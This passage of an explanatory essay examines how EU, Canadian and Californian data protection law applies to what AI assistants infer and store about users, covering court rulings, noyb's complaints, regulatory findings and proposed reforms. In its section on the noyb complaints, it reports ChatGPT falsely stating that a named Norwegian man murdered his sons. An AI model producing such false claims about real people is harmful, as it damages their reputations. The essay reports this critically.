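| Restriction (Article 18) | A pause in using the label while the company checks it | Has exceptions, such as protecting other people's rights |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to guessing her age | The company can refuse if it has compelling reasons |
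| Limits on automated decisions (Article 22) | A review by a human, and a chance to contest the decision | Covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |

The company normally has one month to respond, or three in complex cases, and must give its reasons if it refuses. She can then complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Article 22 may not help her much, because losing advice about wine would hardly count as a significant effect, though losing an account she needs for work might.

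### Is a guess personal data?

The EU's Court of Justice at first interpreted "personal data" narrowly. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal document in which an official had analysed their case. The Court held that the facts about them in the document were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that applicants couldn't check the analysis for accuracy and have it corrected, as they could with a date of birth.

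The Court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017). A trainee accountant in Ireland had failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. It said that opinions and assessments count if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. The label "Probably under 18" easily meets that test. A company might still cite *YS* to withhold the reasoning behind the label, though how far *YS* applies after *Nowak* is debatable.

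*Nowak* also shows that the right to correct an opinion may achieve little. The Court judged accuracy by the purpose of the data. An exam script exists to show what the candidate knew, so a wrong answer is an accurate record, and the candidate can't correct it afterwards. The script would be inaccurate if someone had mixed it up with another candidate's, and the examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they didn't record what the examiner thought.

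The wording of a stored inference therefore matters legally. The teacher can show that "User is 15" is false. But if the record reads "Estimated probability of being under 18: 78%", the company can reply that the system did produce that estimate, so the record is accurate. She would then do better to add a statement of her age and challenge the company's use of the estimate. Confidence values make the uncertainty in a user model clearer, but they could also make the model harder to correct.

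### Explaining a decision

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated them a poor risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of which personal data went into the assessment and how they affected the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but telling people how different data would have changed the outcome may be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

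A useful explanation for the teacher might be, "Without your questions about homework, the estimate would have been 30%." She would then know what to dispute. But the ruling concerns automated decisions covered by Article 22, and most of what an assistant infers only affects its advice.

The same rules can cover a score from an outside supplier. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That reasoning could also apply to a supplier that estimates users' ages for an assistant.

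### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the GDPR protects inferred data less well than the data people supply. In their reading of the *YS* and *Nowak* rulings, data protection law mostly leaves the soundness of an assessment to other laws. A person may therefore be able to see what a company has concluded about them but not challenge how it reached that conclusion.

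They propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that harm privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

1. *The evidence.* Why is it acceptable to infer age from questions about homework?
2. *The use.* Why does the inferred age matter for this purpose?
3. *The reliability.* How accurate are the data and the method?

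The person could challenge the inference afterwards. The third requirement would help the teacher most. At present she can argue only about her own case, but under this requirement the company would have to admit that about half of the people it flags are adults.

One objection is that data protection law already covers too much. Nadezhda Purtova warned in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that almost any information could come to count as personal data, which would make the law's demanding duties impossible to meet. Limiting the new right to high-risk inferences reduces this problem, but someone has to decide which inferences are high-risk. This is hard because the risk depends partly on where an inference appears. For example, "may feel work pressure while sick" sounds mild in a chat about soup but could be damaging in a message to the user's employer.

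Another reply is that existing law can provide the same protection. The GDPR requires fair processing and accurate data, and *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, both decided after Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote, strengthened people's rights over scores. But those rulings don't cover the many inferences that never lead to a significant decision.

The right is also hard to apply to language models in practice. A credit agency chooses which scores to calculate, whereas an assistant may infer someone's age, income and health while writing a single reply, without anyone having planned it. No company could justify each of these inferences in advance, but it could justify the categories it deliberately estimates and stores, such as age. The right therefore seems workable for stored inferences but not for those a model makes only while writing a reply.

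### Two complaints about ChatGPT

The two best-known attempts to use these rights on an assistant are complaints by the Austrian campaign group noyb about false statements that ChatGPT made from its training, not its memory feature. The first, described in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), was about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, the group's founder. OpenAI told him that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about him as well. According to noyb, OpenAI also failed to tell him what data it held about him or where they came from.

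The second case was more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. OpenAI later had ChatGPT search the web when asked about people, after which it stopped repeating the story. noyb still wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, because hiding a falsehood doesn't remove it from the system.

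Neither man has received a decision. The Austrian regulator tried to settle the first case, then found that it wasn't solely responsible, and the complaint was with the Irish regulator by January 2025, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. OpenAI answered the access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* shows the case still pending nearly two and a half years after noyb filed it. The Irish regulator also leads on the Holmen complaint, which noyb listed as pending 20 months after filing. The law gives a company a month to respond, but a user who disputes the response may wait years for a decision.

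It isn't settled whether the law applies to invented statements. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen argues that a false output counts as personal data only if it appears factual. By that test, the murder story would presumably qualify and an obvious joke would not. Jansen also points out that a hallucination isn't a copy of a false record in the training data. If so, there may be no record to correct.

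Regulators have criticised OpenAI over accuracy but achieved little. A task force of EU data protection authorities found that warning users about possible errors was not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR breaches, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

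### What Canadian regulators found

The fullest official account of how OpenAI handles these requests comes from Canada, whose privacy laws differ from the GDPR. Federal and provincial regulators investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that OpenAI had not given people adequate means to access, correct and delete their information (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026).

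The account files that users could download were hard to read and sometimes incomplete. OpenAI had a way to request more, but it was not easy to find. OpenAI disclosed information from its training data only if it could verify that the information belonged uniquely to the person asking, so someone with a common name might learn only that the name appeared somewhere in the data.

Correction requests had to pass the same check. If OpenAI couldn't fix a confirmed error, it put the person's details on a blocklist, which kept them out of ChatGPT's answers. It treated deletion requests similarly and also filtered the details out of future training, saying it could not feasibly remove them from an existing model. A person whose identity OpenAI couldn't verify got neither remedy.

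OpenAI disputed most of the findings but made changes. It can now block a single detail about a public figure without blocking everything else, which it had told Schrems it couldn't do. It also promised to make its data exports easier to read by early November 2026, and to tell users who request one how to challenge its accuracy or completeness. The federal regulator accepted the case as conditionally resolved, but the British Columbia and Alberta regulators did not, because they found that OpenAI had no valid consent for the data it had collected from the web.

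### From a saved sentence to a set of weights

Applied to the different kinds of user model, the European rights become steadily harder to use:

| User model | What an access request should produce | What correction could mean | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and saved facts | The text | Rewording or deleting it | Very little |
| Memory summary | The summary and anything it leaves out | Correcting the passage and its sources | Whether the display is complete |
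| Chat history | The conversations | Adding a statement, since the user did write the messages | Whether the user can learn what the assistant infers from them |
| User embedding or personal reward weights | The numbers, with an explanation | Recalculating them | What form is intelligible |
| Weights of a general model | What the model outputs about the person, and any traceable training data | Blocking the output or retraining | Whether the weights contain personal data |
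| Activations | Usually nothing, because the system doesn't keep them | Stating the correct fact in the conversation | Whether a momentary estimate counts |

The right of access works reasonably well in practice for saved text, since participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used it to obtain their ChatGPT memories. According to rough labeling by GPT-4o, 54% of participants had memories containing specially protected data. They could look for these entries and ask OpenAI to delete them.

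A vector that a company keeps for one user's account is very probably personal data, because it relates to an identifiable person. In a 2023 ruling on another Austrian credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a copy of someone's data must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction. Those two requirements conflict for a vector, because a user couldn't understand a printout of 512 raw numbers, and a description such as "You like short answers" may misstate what the numbers do. The company could supply both, along with examples of how the assistant's replies would differ without the vector.

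Users also can't count on taking a vector to a competitor. The GDPR's right to data portability covers data that people have provided, but guidance from EU regulators excludes what a company infers from those data. A user could therefore move three years of chats to a new assistant without anything the old one had inferred from them.

Regulators disagree about whether a model's general weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to the inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators have to assess how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from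 it. If the weights do contain personal data, a regulator could in principle order a correction, though nobody yet knows how to make one reliably.

### What the digital omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the digital omnibus. They are not yet law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026, but talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own.

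The Commission's version would have narrowed the definition of personal data so that information that could identify someone would not always count. Companies might then have argued that a vector stored without a name fell outside the law. The Council kept the existing definition.

The right of access is at greater risk. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission's proposal would let people use this right only for data protection purposes. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests they consider abusive. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Researchers have also relied on such requests to study ChatGPT's memory, and a company might call either use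 abusive.

The Commission also wanted Article 22 to allow automated decisions under certain conditions, rather than ban them with exceptions. The Council's first draft seemed to drop that idea, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Agence Europe reports that a later draft restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing except in certain cases.

noyb's *AI*, published in September 2026, says that a leaked Council draft would presume that AI companies' interests outweigh those of the people whose data they use. That presumption would weaken objections under Article 21, which depend on weighing those interests.

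### California counts inferences by name

The EU left its courts to decide whether inferences count as personal information, but the California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly includes them. It covers inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes, and an assistant's user model fits this description closely. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to its internally generated inferences, though the business can keep its algorithm secret.

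The rights to delete and correct information are weaker. The right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, which doesn't clearly include what it inferred. Californians can ask for corrections, and the business has to weigh the evidence and consider whether the information is objective or subjective. If the business isn't the source of the information and has no documents to support it, the consumer's word may be enough. The teacher couldn't rely on that rule, because the company is the source of the guess about her age.

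Rules that California adopted in 2025 also cover automated technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. People will be able to ask how the system reached its result. They will also be able to opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. This gives people a clear right to contest decisions in those areas, but it doesn't cover smaller matters such as an assistant withholding wine suggestions.

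### Regulating the settings page

All these rights depend on someone making a request. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, suggest regulating what users see. They studied 22 AI agents and identified six features that the law could require, one of which is memory that users can inspect, add to, change and delete. The controls would have to be easy to find and reachable in as few clicks as possible. They cite the unsubscribe link that several countries require in marketing emails as a precedent.

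Cookie banners are a less encouraging precedent. They also give people formal control, but many people dismiss them, and the Council's omnibus position is now meant to reduce their number. Few people open the pages that show their profiles, so a law requiring a memory page could produce another display that hardly anyone uses. Companies could then cite the page as proof that users had accepted its contents.

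Feng and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want researchers to test how such rules affect users, in case the rules backfire, and independent evaluators to check that each feature works as it should. A display that few users open can still be valuable if evaluators examine it. Evaluators could run before-and-after deletion tests like those in HEAMS. An unsubscribe link doesn't need such a test, because anyone can tell whether the emails have stopped.

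They also recommend regulating first where companies have the least reason to act voluntarily. The makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already offer editable memory because it makes their products more useful. These companies have less reason to show everything the assistant uses, and ChatGPT's display became less complete when it moved from a full list to a summary. Requiring a complete display would therefore change more than requiring an edit button.
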